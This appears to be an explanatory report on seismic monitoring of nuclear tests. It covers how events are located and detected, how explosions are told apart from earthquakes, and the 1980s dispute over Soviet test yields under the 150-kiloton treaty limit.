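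| 1994 solution | Error in position | Error in origin time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Monitoring System, automatic | 102 km, to the north-west | 13.0 s late |
| Intelligent Monitoring System, after an analyst's review | 107 km, to the east-south-east | 5.1 s early |
| NORSAR array alone, automatic | 287 km, to the east-south-east | 12.9 s early |
| US Geological Survey, worldwide network | 5 km, to the north | 2.2 s early |

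The first three solutions were far off, even though the arrival times were good to within a second, because all the arrays were on the same side of the explosion. If a program places the event farther from Europe and gives it an earlier start time, the predicted arrival times at every array are still nearly right. The errors in the table follow this pattern. The two solutions that are too far east are also too early, and the one that is too close to Europe is too late. The analyst's review moved the estimated location to the other side of the test site without reducing the error.

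The NORSAR array on its own had to estimate the distance from the apparent velocity. Its automatic system used 14.87 km per second instead of 14.46, the value that fits the test site. This error of less than 3% added more than 260 km to the distance. NORSAR also lists a reprocessed solution that is only 12 km off, but it lists exactly the same round coordinates for the October explosion, so the analysts apparently entered the test site's position themselves.

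The Geological Survey did far better because it had stations all around China. An error of 100 km leaves about 31,000 square kilometres to search, compared with about 80 for an error of 5 km.

Waldhauser and colleagues reduced the location error from 5 km to less than 1 km by locating 19 Lop Nor explosions together. Waves from two nearby explosions take almost the same path to a distant station, so an error in the travel-time table affects both equally and cancels when one arrival time is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference shows how far apart the explosions were. This method accurately places the explosions relative to one another but doesn't fix their exact position on the map, so the team shifted the whole pattern to fit test shafts visible in satellite images. The June 1994 explosion then fell 120 metres from a shaft. The match is good evidence but not fully independent,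 because the team had already used the shafts to position the pattern.

### Searching for a known signal

To measure some of those time differences to a hundredth of a second, the team compared the shapes of the recorded waves. The same comparison, waveform cross-correlation, can detect signals too weak for STA/LTA. The analyst takes a clear record of an earlier event as a template, and a computer slides it along new data, calculating at each moment:

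C = Σ(x·y) / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Here x is the template, y is the stretch of new data and Σ means a sum over all their points. C is 1 if the shapes match exactly, however small the new signal is, and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. According to Kitov, this method can pick out a signal even from computer-generated random noise about ten times larger.

Advocates claim that correlation lowers the detection threshold tenfold in amplitude, or one magnitude unit. *The detection of low magnitude seismic events using array-based waveform correlation* (Gibbons and Ringdal, 2006) gives the clearest demonstration, using eight small explosions in an underground cavity. Standard array processing detected only one of them, while correlation found all eight. Schaff and Waldhauser (2010) found the same one-unit gain over STA/LTA for similar events in China, with about one false alarm a day. *An example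 of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), which applies the method to a disputed date, also summarizes earlier trials at the IDC. IDC analysts reviewed the events that correlation found, and the ones that met their rules added 50 to 70% to the official list. Kitov has worked on the method for more than a decade, so this is a developer's account, though other people reviewed the events.

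The tenfold figure is credible only for places where an earlier event has left a good template. The new event must lie within several kilometres of the old one if the station is at regional distance, or within tens of kilometres if the station is far away. Even explosions at the same place can produce different records if the firing procedure changes, as has happened with military explosions on Russia's Kola Peninsula. The aftershocks of a large earthquake are also a problem because they fill the noise with signals that resemble the template.

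An array also helps here, because a real match should appear at every sensor at the right moment. Gibbons, Näsholm and Kværna (2014) report in *A multi-station matched filter and coherent network processing approach* that checking for this removes vast numbers of false alarms.

A country's first test at a new site may have no template nearby. Machine learning could help, because a neural network can learn from many labelled records what arrivals generally look like. The IDC's software already includes small neural networks for the narrower job of sorting signals from single stations into noise, distant P waves, regional P waves and S waves. Newer networks pick arrivals directly from the trace and have found many small earthquakes that older catalogues missed. But most of those earthquakes were close to the stations, and networks trained on nearby earthquakes tend to do poorly on teleseismic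 signals. There are also few nuclear tests to train them on. Success with local earthquakes is therefore weak evidence that these networks can find a small, distant test.

### Missed events and false events

A detector can miss a real event or report one that never happened. Lowering its threshold reduces the first error and increases the second.

Requiring matching detections at several stations makes low thresholds usable. In his study of the disputed date, Kitov set the threshold low enough that each station made about one detection a minute, and accepted arrivals within 2 seconds of the predicted time. If all these detections were random noise, three stations would produce about six false events a day for one possible source (1,440 × 4/60 × 4/60). With one detection every ten minutes at each station, there would be one false event about every five months. Cutting false detections tenfold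 therefore cuts false events a thousandfold, but the higher threshold also misses some weak signals. Real systems apply further checks, which reduce the number of false events, but they also search many possible sources, which increases it.

The number of analysts sets another limit. Kitov reports that after the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, the IDC's computers produced more candidate events than its staff could review. If analysts are already fully occupied, lowering the detection threshold mostly gives them more noise to review.

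Checking a catalogue's entries can reveal false events but not missed ones, so seismologists estimate the number of missed events indirectly. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a steady proportion, so a catalogue with fewer small ones than expected must be missing some. For a region around Lop Nor, Kitov finds that the IDC's reviewed list starts to contain fewer events than expected below about magnitude 4.0.

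Another way is to watch a single site and use the noise at each moment to calculate the largest event that could have gone unnoticed there. Ringdal and Kvaerna (1993) report a limit of about magnitude 2.5 for Novaya Zemlya, a Russian test site within regional distance of the Scandinavian arrays. They also tried the method on Lop Nor for five days, using three arrays, all at teleseismic distance.

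## Telling an explosion from an earthquake

After locating an event, analysts have to decide what caused it. Seismologists call this discrimination, and it is often easy for large events. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026) recalls putting two seismograms on the final exam of an introductory earthquake course in California. Most students could tell which one was the explosion.

Small events are harder to identify, and there are far more of them. Each year there are about 7,000 earthquakes of mb 4 and above and more than 60,000 of mb 3 and above, according to *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009). A few hundred mine blasts a year also reach mb 3. The IDC therefore starts by using simple rules to screen out events that are clearly natural. Many of the remaining events are also earthquakes.

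Seismology alone cannot show that a single explosion was nuclear. A chemical explosion of the same size sends out similar waves, so the proof usually comes from radioactive debris.

### Two kinds of source

An explosion pushes rock outward from a small, shallow source and produces mostly P waves, while slip on a fault produces mostly S waves. The slipping blocks squeeze the rock ahead of them and stretch the rock behind them, so an earthquake's P waves begin with a push in some directions and a pull in others.

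Earthquakes and explosions also differ in source size and duration. According to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), an earthquake ruptures a surface that is large compared with the cavity an explosion makes, and the rupture lasts longer than the explosion's sudden push. An earthquake therefore generates more long-period waves than an explosion, which generates mostly short-period waves.

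### Location and depth

Analysts first check whether anyone could have set off an explosion at the estimated position. Far out at sea, an explosion in the water would also have sent sound to underwater microphones. On land, the most useful clue is depth, because nobody can place a bomb more than about 10 km down. The IDC screens out an event if it is 97.5% confident that the source was deeper.

This rule removes only about 15% of the events in the IDC's reviewed bulletin. Depths calculated from arrival times alone are unreliable for events shallower than about 50 km, and the IDC adds a margin of around 20 km for errors in its model of the Earth. Many ordinary earthquakes in the crust therefore stay on the list.

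The reflected wave that follows the P wave gives a much better depth estimate, if analysts can find it at three or more distant stations. Bowers and Selby report that doing this routinely has proved harder than seismologists expected. Another clue is a short-period surface wave called Rg, which is strong only when the source is within about 3 km of the surface. But Rg rarely travels more than 150 km, so a station usually has to be in the same country as the event to record it.

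A reliable depth of 20 km rules out an explosion at any magnitude, but a shallow depth proves little because many earthquakes are also shallow.

### Direction of first motion

The Geneva experts of 1958 based their plan on the direction of the first ground motion, which should be upward at every station for an explosion but downward at some stations for an earthquake. The method needs clear records from stations in many directions, and small events rarely produce them.

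Filtering can make it harder to tell which way the ground first moved. On 12 August 2000, two explosions sank the Russian submarine *Kursk* in the Barents Sea. The second registered as magnitude 3.5, and several researchers read its first motion as downward, which would suggest that something had collapsed. Bowers and Selby went back to the unfiltered records, removed the noise more gently, and found that the ground had first moved upward. The P wave had started slowly, and the usual filters had almost erased its first swing.

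Some earthquakes also look like explosions even when the records are excellent. On 13 March 2003, an mb 4.3 event near China's Lop Nor test site sent simple P waves to distant stations, all starting with upward motion. It was an earthquake on a sloping fault, where the upper block rode up over the lower one. Such an earthquake pushes rock away above and below the source and pulls it inward from the sides. The waves that reach distant stations leave the source steeply downward, so those stations all record a push. Only much closer stations could have recorded the pull.

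### Comparing surface waves with body waves

Early work with nearby stations in the western United States gave discouraging results. Seismologists turned to distant monitoring after an experimental array in Wyoming recorded clear P waves from explosions in Kazakhstan and Algeria. Research in the 1960s then showed that explosions generally had a smaller Ms than earthquakes with the same mb. This comparison, known as Ms:mb, became the main method for telling distant explosions from earthquakes.

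The IDC's experimental rule draws a line between the two groups:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

It treats events above the line as earthquakes and leaves those below it on the list. Here is the rule applied to three events, with magnitudes from Bowers and Selby:

| Event | mb | Ms | Ms on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian nuclear test, 11 May 1998 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.05 | −0.75 |
| Earthquake near Lop Nor, 13 March 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 | +0.45 |
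| North Korean nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | +0.10 |

After correction for distance, the earthquake's P waves were about a fifth as large as the Indian test's, but its surface waves were twice as large. An earthquake with the same mb as the test, 5.0, that lay exactly on the line would have an Ms of 4.05 and surface waves between five and six times as large as the test's.

The North Korean test falls on the earthquake side of the Ms:mb line. Bowers and Selby conclude that the rule may not be valid for small events. They call it robust above about mb 4.5, and most of the early evidence comes from events larger than that.

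Measuring the surface waves was already difficult in the early trials. Filson and Bungum (1971) used the new NORSAR array to compare earthquakes and presumed explosions in central Asia. They took each event's location and mb from a US bulletin, so almost all their own work was finding and measuring surface waves. An explosion of about mb 4.5 produces surface waves so weak that only stations at regional distance are likely to record them. A large earthquake elsewhere can also hide them, because its surface waves may last for hours.

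A theoretical study, *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods*, helps explain why the groups overlap at small magnitudes. It found that the contrast between an outward push and slip on a fault accounts, on average, for only about 0.35 magnitude units of the separation. Slip also sends stronger waves in some directions than in others, which scatters the earthquake values by about half a unit either way. When a small explosion is close to the surface, the reflected P wave follows the direct one so closely that the two interfere, which can reduce both mb and the difference analysts look for.

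Researchers disagree about how general the overlap is. Some find that earthquakes and explosions around the Nevada test site stay separate at small magnitudes, unlike those in Eurasia. Explosions can also complicate the comparison by releasing strain already stored in the rock, which creates additional surface waves. Of 71 explosions at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seven produced surface waves that were upside down in all or most directions, presumably because of released strain. Ms:mb still works on the explosions of this kind that seismologists have studied, but Bowers and Selby say it isn't clear why.

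### Comparing P and S waves at regional distance

Researchers turned back to nearby stations in the late 1970s, when the goal became identifying explosions below mb 4. Methods for distant events usually need an event to be about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold to identify it. A regional method could in principle identify nearly everything the network detects, because at least one station is likely to be close enough for a clear record.

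*M_L:M_0 as a regional seismic discriminant* also compared short and long periods, but took both measurements from regional records. The short-period measurement was local magnitude, from waves of about one second, and the long-period one was seismic moment, a measure of the source's strength. Among 299 earthquakes and 178 explosions, the explosions' local magnitudes were more than 0.5 units larger than those of earthquakes with the same moment.

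The more widely used approach compares the sizes of the P and S waves. Explosions have a higher P-to-S ratio, but the difference is reliable only above about two oscillations per second. The IDC's experimental version measures waves at six to eight oscillations per second, divides Pn by the larger of Sn and Lg, and uses stations between about 330 and 1,900 km away.

Mark Fisk, an American seismologist, suggested an explanation in 2006. The waves from a source are about equally strong at all frequencies up to a certain point, the corner frequency, and weaker above it. Fisk proposed that for explosions the corner frequency is lower for S waves than for P waves, so at high frequencies the S waves would be weak while the P waves were still strong. Smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies, so analysts have to use higher frequencies to identify them, and higher-frequency waves die out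 sooner on the way to the station. How explosions produce S waves at all is still poorly understood.

The ratio also depends heavily on the path. In one comparison, P waves varied by up to a factor of eight within the NORSAR array, while S waves hardly varied. In another, P waves varied by a factor of 20 across a network in Kyrgyzstan. Averaging over several stations reduces this problem. The IDC also uses past earthquakes to map the expected ratio at each station for waves from each area. Where it has no past earthquakes, it uses a worldwide average, so the method is weakest in places that have never had a recorded earthquake or explosion.

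Automatic processing can also introduce mistakes. After one of the Pakistani tests of 1998, a program apparently paired the test's S wave with the P wave of a nearby earthquake, and the comparison of the two waves failed to identify the explosion.

The 2006 North Korean test is the best argument for regional methods. Two studies found that its P/S ratios distinguished it from earthquakes, although Ms:mb had placed it on the edge of the earthquake group.

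### Moment tensors

The methods so far each measure one or two features of the record. A moment tensor describes the whole source with six numbers, which give the strength of the pushes, pulls and shears acting on the rock. To find them, a computer uses a model of the Earth to calculate the ground motion that each would cause at each station, and looks for the combination that best matches the records:

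recorded motion = m₁G₁ + m₂G₂ + … + m₆G₆

The m values are the six unknown strengths, and each G is the calculated motion for a source of strength 1. The computer repeats the fit for different depths and keeps the best fit. Three of the six strengths describe pushes or pulls along the north-south, east-west and vertical directions. For a pure explosion, these three are equal and positive, and the other three are zero. For slip on a fault, the same three add up to zero, because the rock changes shape without changing volume. Seismologists call the pattern for simple slip a double couple.

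This analysis needs clear long-period records from several directions and a good model of the ground between source and stations. Such records are often unavailable for small events. Even with good data, the result may not be unique, because an explosion that also releases stored strain can produce much the same records as other combinations of sources.

### The Lop Nor earthquake of 27 February 2022

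The mb 4.8 event near Lop Nor on 27 February 2022 was large enough for most of these methods, and its location was suspicious. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre's public listing (EMSC, 2022) included data from agencies in Germany, Russia, the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries, and gave the depth as 10 km, probably a default value.

In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) located the event together with past nuclear tests whose positions were well known, and put it about 25 km north-west of the part of the site where China had tested in tunnels. On records from central Asia, its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the area than those of the tests.

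The moment tensor gave a depth of 20 to 25 km, which agreed with reflected waves recorded in Alaska. The source showed almost no change in volume, and 72% of it matched a double couple on a fault where one block moved up over the other. A source can depart from simple slip without changing volume, so the remaining 28% does not mean that the event was 28% explosion. Signals were weaker in China, Europe and Australia than in central Asia and Alaska, probably because the earthquake sent out stronger waves in some directions than in others.

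The depth is the most convincing evidence, because no drill has ever reached 15 km. First motion would have been a poor guide, because a fault of this kind can produce the same upward motion at distant stations that misled people in 2003. An event in June 2020, which a US official called a Chinese nuclear test, had a magnitude of about 2.75, too small to provide this range of evidence.

### Mine blasts and collapses

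Mines usually set off their charges in sequence, fractions of a second apart. This spreads the push over time and weakens the short-period P waves, so mine blasts in Wyoming and China fell in or near the earthquake group on Ms:mb. At one Wyoming mine, the timing system failed and many charges went off together. This raised the mb to 4.39 but hardly changed the surface waves, so the blast looked like a contained explosion.

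Comparing P and S waves does little to refute a state's claim that its test was a mine blast, because both are explosions. Mine tremors (sudden rock movements in mines) also resemble explosions on many of the traditional measures. Bowers and Selby think analysts can resolve such cases by combining first motion, models of the surface waves and regional ratios.

When a cavity collapses, the rock moves inward, so the first motion should be downward and the moment tensor should show a loss of volume. *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) reports that a magnitude 4.1 event occurred about eight and a half minutes after the country's largest test, on 3 September 2017, and that seismologists interpreted it as the collapse of the new cavity. A mine can collapse too, but a collapse minutes after an explosion at a known test site is further evidence of a test.

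### Earthquakes that the tests set off

Seismologists recorded a handful of earthquakes after underground tests near a Nevada test site in the 1970s and near a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in 1989, according to State of the Planet (2018), but could not locate them precisely. They were able to locate later ones precisely in North Korea. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *North Korea’s 2017 Bomb Test Set Off Later Earthquakes, New Analysis Finds* describes a group of earthquakes that at first appeared scattered. More precise locations put them in a row 700 metres long, about 5 km from the 2017 explosion.

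In September 2026 a South Korean and Chinese team published a much longer record in the journal *Science*. The team searched data from 2008 to May 2025 for signals that matched known earthquakes near the site, and found 1,399 events. The Korea Times' *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (2026) reports that only about 60 of them came before the 2017 test. Activity picked up about 20 days after that test and then increased for years, whereas earthquakes after an explosion normally fade within weeks. The largest reached magnitude 3.4. The team located 955 of the events, which clustered along two fault zones.

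Most of the earthquakes at North Korea's nuclear test site were within 1 km of the surface, whereas earthquakes in Korea typically start about 15 km down, so depth is almost useless for telling them from explosions. Before the tests, the site was so quiet that any seismic event there would have attracted attention, but that is no longer true. Metcalfe's *North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain into an earthquake hot spot* quotes the research team's warning that such earthquakes may "blur distinctions between explosion-related and tectonic events".

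The problem is serious mainly for very small or muffled tests. Even North Korea's first and smallest test, at mb 3.94, was about half a unit larger than the largest of these earthquakes, though the magnitude scales may differ slightly. *The seismicity around the DPRK test site* (2025), a conference poster, reports that IMS arrays in South Korea and Russia can detect events there below magnitude 2. The new earthquakes may even help, since they show what natural events at this site look like at each station. Comparing an explosion with a nearby earthquake also cancels most of the effect of the path the waves travel.

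### Machine-learning classifiers

Machine learning could take over some of the sorting. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 records from the north-western United States to train and test programs that sort them into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as rockfalls, and noise. The best neural networks, which worked from images of how each record's frequencies change over time, were right more than 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the best program based on measurements that people had chosen in advance. Many studies that separate only two kinds of event report accuracy above 95%.

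Even 95% accuracy is not very good for treaty monitoring. More than 20,000 earthquakes a year reach mb 3.5, so a program that mislabelled 5% of them would report at least 1,000 false explosions a year. North Korea's six nuclear tests are the only ones any country has announced this century. Combining data from several stations should reduce the errors, but almost every alarm would still be false.

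These programs also learned from different explosions. The ones in the American data are mostly quarry blasts, and analysts labelled some of them as blasts partly because they happened near known quarries. Most underground nuclear tests took place at a few sites, and Bowers and Selby quote a warning that statistics from such a collection may be unreliable. The testers buried their devices deep enough to contain the radioactivity and generally did not try to hide the seismic waves. A state breaking the ban might test differently, and a program trained on the old tests might miss it.

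Bowers and Selby favour a method that avoids some of this problem. Analysts use the thousands of available examples to teach a program what earthquakes in an area normally look like, and the program flags anything unusual. It could flag a test at a site with no previous explosions, but it would also flag every odd earthquake, and analysts would have to examine those one by one.

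## Estimating yield and the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Once analysts know that an event was an explosion, they can estimate its yield, which was the difficult part of monitoring the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The charge depended on a correction of a few tenths of a magnitude unit for the difference between the ground under Kazakhstan and Nevada.

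### From magnitude to yield

To convert an explosion's magnitude to a yield, seismologists use a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

mb = a + b log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and b is the number of magnitude units added when the yield rises tenfold. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published versions for Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, and for the American site in Nevada. Both apply to explosions in hard rock below the water table:

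Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The value of a depends partly on the rock around the bomb. Hard, wet rock transmits the shock well, while dry, porous rock absorbs much of it as the pores close. The value also depends on the mantle below, which P waves cross on their way to a distant station. The mantle under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The mantle under Semipalatinsk is colder and solid, so the waves come through much stronger.

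The value of b is below 1 partly because a larger explosion puts more of its energy into waves longer than the one-second waves that mb measures. The site also affects b, because hot mantle absorbs the shortest waves most. This tends to weaken the signals of small explosions more than those of large ones, which makes b larger.

A test at Semipalatinsk exactly at the treaty limit has this magnitude:

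4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

An analyst who put the same magnitude into the Nevada formula would get:

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so Y is about 470 kilotons

A legal test would therefore appear to have about three times its true yield. Seismologists use the term "bias" for the difference in magnitude between explosions of the same yield at the two sites. With these formulas, the bias is 0.53 magnitude units at 1 kiloton and 0.40 at 150 kilotons.

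### Early signs of the bias

In 1960 Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground, had produced the signal expected from 5 kilotons under the conditions of the Rainier test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter did not accept this because the Soviet side had supplied no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet report understandable in light of the bias.

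The United States found the same effect on its own territory in 1965, when it fired an 80-kiloton test called Long Shot on an Alaskan island. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The formula was originally based on data from Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. The mantle is hot under both sites, so the French tests did not expose the problem.

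### The data exchange that waited for ratification

The choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with seismology. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US arms control agency recommended 75, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow in 1974. Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, then raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. The two governments also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, since weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

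The treaty's original protocol would have helped with the bias. Each side was to give the other the yields of two tests in every geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that the other side could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only at ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988. Even then, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, the treaty gave neither side a way to check that the yields it received were true.

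### A correction that was too small

Researchers in the US Defense Department demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s and published their results with the department's clearance. One of them, Jack Evernden, later described what followed in a magazine article with the defence analyst Gerald Marsh, *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987). They wrote that the government refused to accept the results until 1977. It then adopted a bias of 0.2, although it had evidence that the true value for Semipalatinsk was at least 0.40, and never explained why. Evernden was defending his own research, but later measurements support him on the size of the bias.

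The choice became more important as Soviet tests grew larger. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had an mb of 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976, and later ones reached 6.2. The table shows the yield that Evernden and Marsh's version of the Nevada formula (log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95) gives for an mb of 6.2 after the bias is subtracted from the magnitude.

| Assumed bias | Yield for mb 6.2 |
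|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official figure of 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, from the mix of short and long waves in the signal | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred figure | 173 kilotons |

An official who trusted the 0.2 figure could sincerely believe that the Soviet Union was testing at more than twice the limit. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

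### The case for a larger correction

Surface waves gave seismologists a way to estimate yield that largely avoided the problem. Hot mantle hardly weakens waves with a period of 20 seconds, so the same formula should work at any hard-rock site:

log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1

For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected Nevada formula for mb gave yields three to four times as large as the corrected formula did. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University had published the explosions' magnitudes. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), they concluded that the bias was large and that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 had yields close to 150 kilotons. People who accused Moscow of cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska.

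Sceptics objected that strain released from the rock could have distorted the surface waves. Sykes and Cifuentes tried to avoid this by calibrating their formula with explosions that released little or no strain. Evernden and Marsh considered the objection settled, but it had more merit than they acknowledged. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, found that both strain release and the depth of burial significantly affect the surface waves, and they called yield estimates from Ms low-quality.

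Travel times were better evidence because they did not depend on surface waves. Hot mantle slows and weakens P waves, so the delay at a station indicates how much energy the mantle beneath it absorbs. Soviet bulletins had published arrival times for a station at Semipalatinsk for decades. Evernden used them to calculate a bias of 0.45, with a stated error of only 0.02.

American intelligence on Soviet missiles also supported a larger bias. It put the warheads of several new missiles at 300 to 600 kilotons. With a bias of 0.2, the estimated yields of five tests at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic before 1976 were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With a bias of 0.35, they were 400 to 500 kilotons. This evidence is weaker than the travel times because it assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield.

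Evernden and Marsh also compared the two countries' test programmes. The United States kept most of its yields secret but announced the depth of nearly every Nevada test, and it usually buried a bomb at a depth in feet of about 450 times the cube root of its yield in kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used this rule to estimate the American yields. The early Soviet programme looked like the American one only if the bias was well above 0.35. This is their least convincing argument, because it assumes that both countries designed their weapons in much the same way.

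### Disagreement inside the government

The Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, was not convinced by the evidence of cheating. Michael May of Livermore wrote that, according to its internal documents, the laboratory had found no evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Roger Batzel, the director, repeated this conclusion to Congress in 1985. In 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led the laboratory's treaty verification work, told a Senate committee that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the limit. A weapons laboratory had little reason to excuse Soviet tests, so this testimony counts for more than the same opinion from a test-ban supporter.

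The government was slow to change its official position. In May 1986 the seismologist Paul Richards told a House subcommittee that the government had recently moved closer to Evernden's 1977 conclusion. Censors removed some of his words before releasing the testimony. The constants in the official formula remained classified, so outsiders could argue about the size of the bias but could not check the government's calculation.

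Even with a bias of 0.45, the estimated yields of the largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suspected that the bias was slightly larger, or that the rock or the formula explained the difference. They could not rule out that some tests had slightly exceeded the limit, but they saw no military advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

The Office of Technology Assessment examined all Soviet tests since 1974, more than 200 in total. About ten, depending on the method, had a best estimate above 150 kilotons. Some were expected to, because measurements scatter, and about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear slightly too large. The same methods put about the same number of American tests above the limit.

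The State Department described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. A country could not have relied on this range to cheat, although critics of the treaty treated it as room for cheating. A 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 kilotons or less only about once in 40 attempts, and every further test would increase the risk of exposure. A systematic error is more serious because it shifts every estimate in the same direction and so does not average out.

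Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real dispute was over whether to limit testing further. The Reagan administration opposed stricter limits, and ratifying the treaty quickly would have drawn attention to them. Neither author was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group whose 1986 agreement had put American seismometers near Semipalatinsk. But Livermore's testimony supports their main factual point, that the seismic evidence did not show cheating.

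### The Joint Verification Experiment

The administration wanted to measure yield at the test site. *Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* describes the American method, called CORRTEX, as the administration's alternative to distant seismology. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave progressively shortens the cable by crushing and short-circuiting it. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock is spreading. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. Such methods are called hydrodynamic because rock under that much pressure flows like a fluid.

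In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other make hydrodynamic measurements of one nuclear explosion at its test site. The American explosion was in Nevada in August, and the Soviet one was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Soviet explosion also let seismologists test their own methods. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, combined body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They used formulas from earlier work, so they had not adjusted their method to fit this explosion. Their stated uncertainty was a factor of 1.62 at the 95% level, or a range of 70 to 183 kilotons. Because that range extends above 150 kilotons, the seismic estimate alone could not have excluded a small breach of the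 limit with that confidence.

Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification*, estimated the explosion's yield at 118 kilotons from Lg waves recorded at four stations within 750 km. Their formula was fitted to Lg waves from Nevada, but it worked well in Kazakhstan because Lg waves stay in the crust and so largely avoid Nevada's hot mantle.

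These results made the official bias of 1977 very hard to defend. But they came from a single explosion in one part of the test site, so they could not determine the yield of every earlier test.

### The 1990 protocol

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for the Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties in June 1990. The threshold treaty's protocol let each side make hydrodynamic measurements at the site of the other's tests, as the administration had wanted, when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. Each side could also record those tests at three designated seismic stations on the other's territory. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, each side could send inspectors to examine the rock at the site.

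The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and they came into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Its last test at Semipalatinsk was in October 1989, and its last anywhere was on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990. The United States therefore never used the new rights to measure a Soviet weapons test. In the 14 years between the treaty's effective date and its ratification, the two countries carried out nearly 500 underground explosions, and almost all the monitoring was done from a distance.

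### What the published yields showed

Soviet scientists published yields for some Semipalatinsk explosions in 1989. Ringdal (1989), at NORSAR, compared four of them with their seismic magnitudes. Magnitudes from Lg waves matched the yields much more closely than mb did. Two explosions in different parts of the Shagan River area at Semipalatinsk differed by 0.13 units in mb after he allowed for their yields. Ringdal and a colleague had already found a difference of 0.15 between the same areas by comparing P waves with Lg waves. A difference of 0.13 units changes a yield estimate by a factor of about 1.5, so even a formula for Semipalatinsk as a whole could give inaccurate yields.

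Lg measurements were also consistent across stations. Ringdal (1990), in *Detection and yield estimation studies*, reports that magnitudes from stations in several countries typically agreed with NORSAR's to about 0.03 units, equivalent to about 10% in yield. However, the yield estimates could all have been wrong by the same amount if the formula for converting magnitude to yield was wrong.

Russia announced more yields in the early 1990s. Howe and colleagues found that these fitted a new formula for Semipalatinsk very closely when they used mb values from a fixed set of stations. Using the same stations matters because, by the formula given earlier, an mb of 6.1 means about 160 kilotons and 6.2 about 215. Changing which stations are averaged could therefore make a test near the limit look like a clear violation. The announced yields are also the tester's own figures, except where the other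 side made its own measurement, as in 1988.

The comparison with Soviet records continues. *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights for today's nuclear monitoring* (2008) reports that Richards and his colleagues were checking old Western estimates against newly published records of the 456 tests at Semipalatinsk. In *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Peacock (2026) used announced yields to fit a separate formula for the engineering explosions that the Soviet Union carried out at many places away from its test sites.

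### The uncertainty that remains

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1988 that seismologists could determine yields in Nevada to within a factor of 1.3, and expected about the same for Soviet tests near 150 kilotons once calibration explosions had fixed the formula. At that accuracy, 95 out of 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons. It thought a factor of 1.5 was possible without calibration if seismologists combined P waves, surface waves and Lg waves. Combining methods reduces their random errors but not a bias they share. Sykes and Ekstrom's factor of 1.62 suggests that 1.3 was optimistic for an estimate based only on distant body and surface waves.

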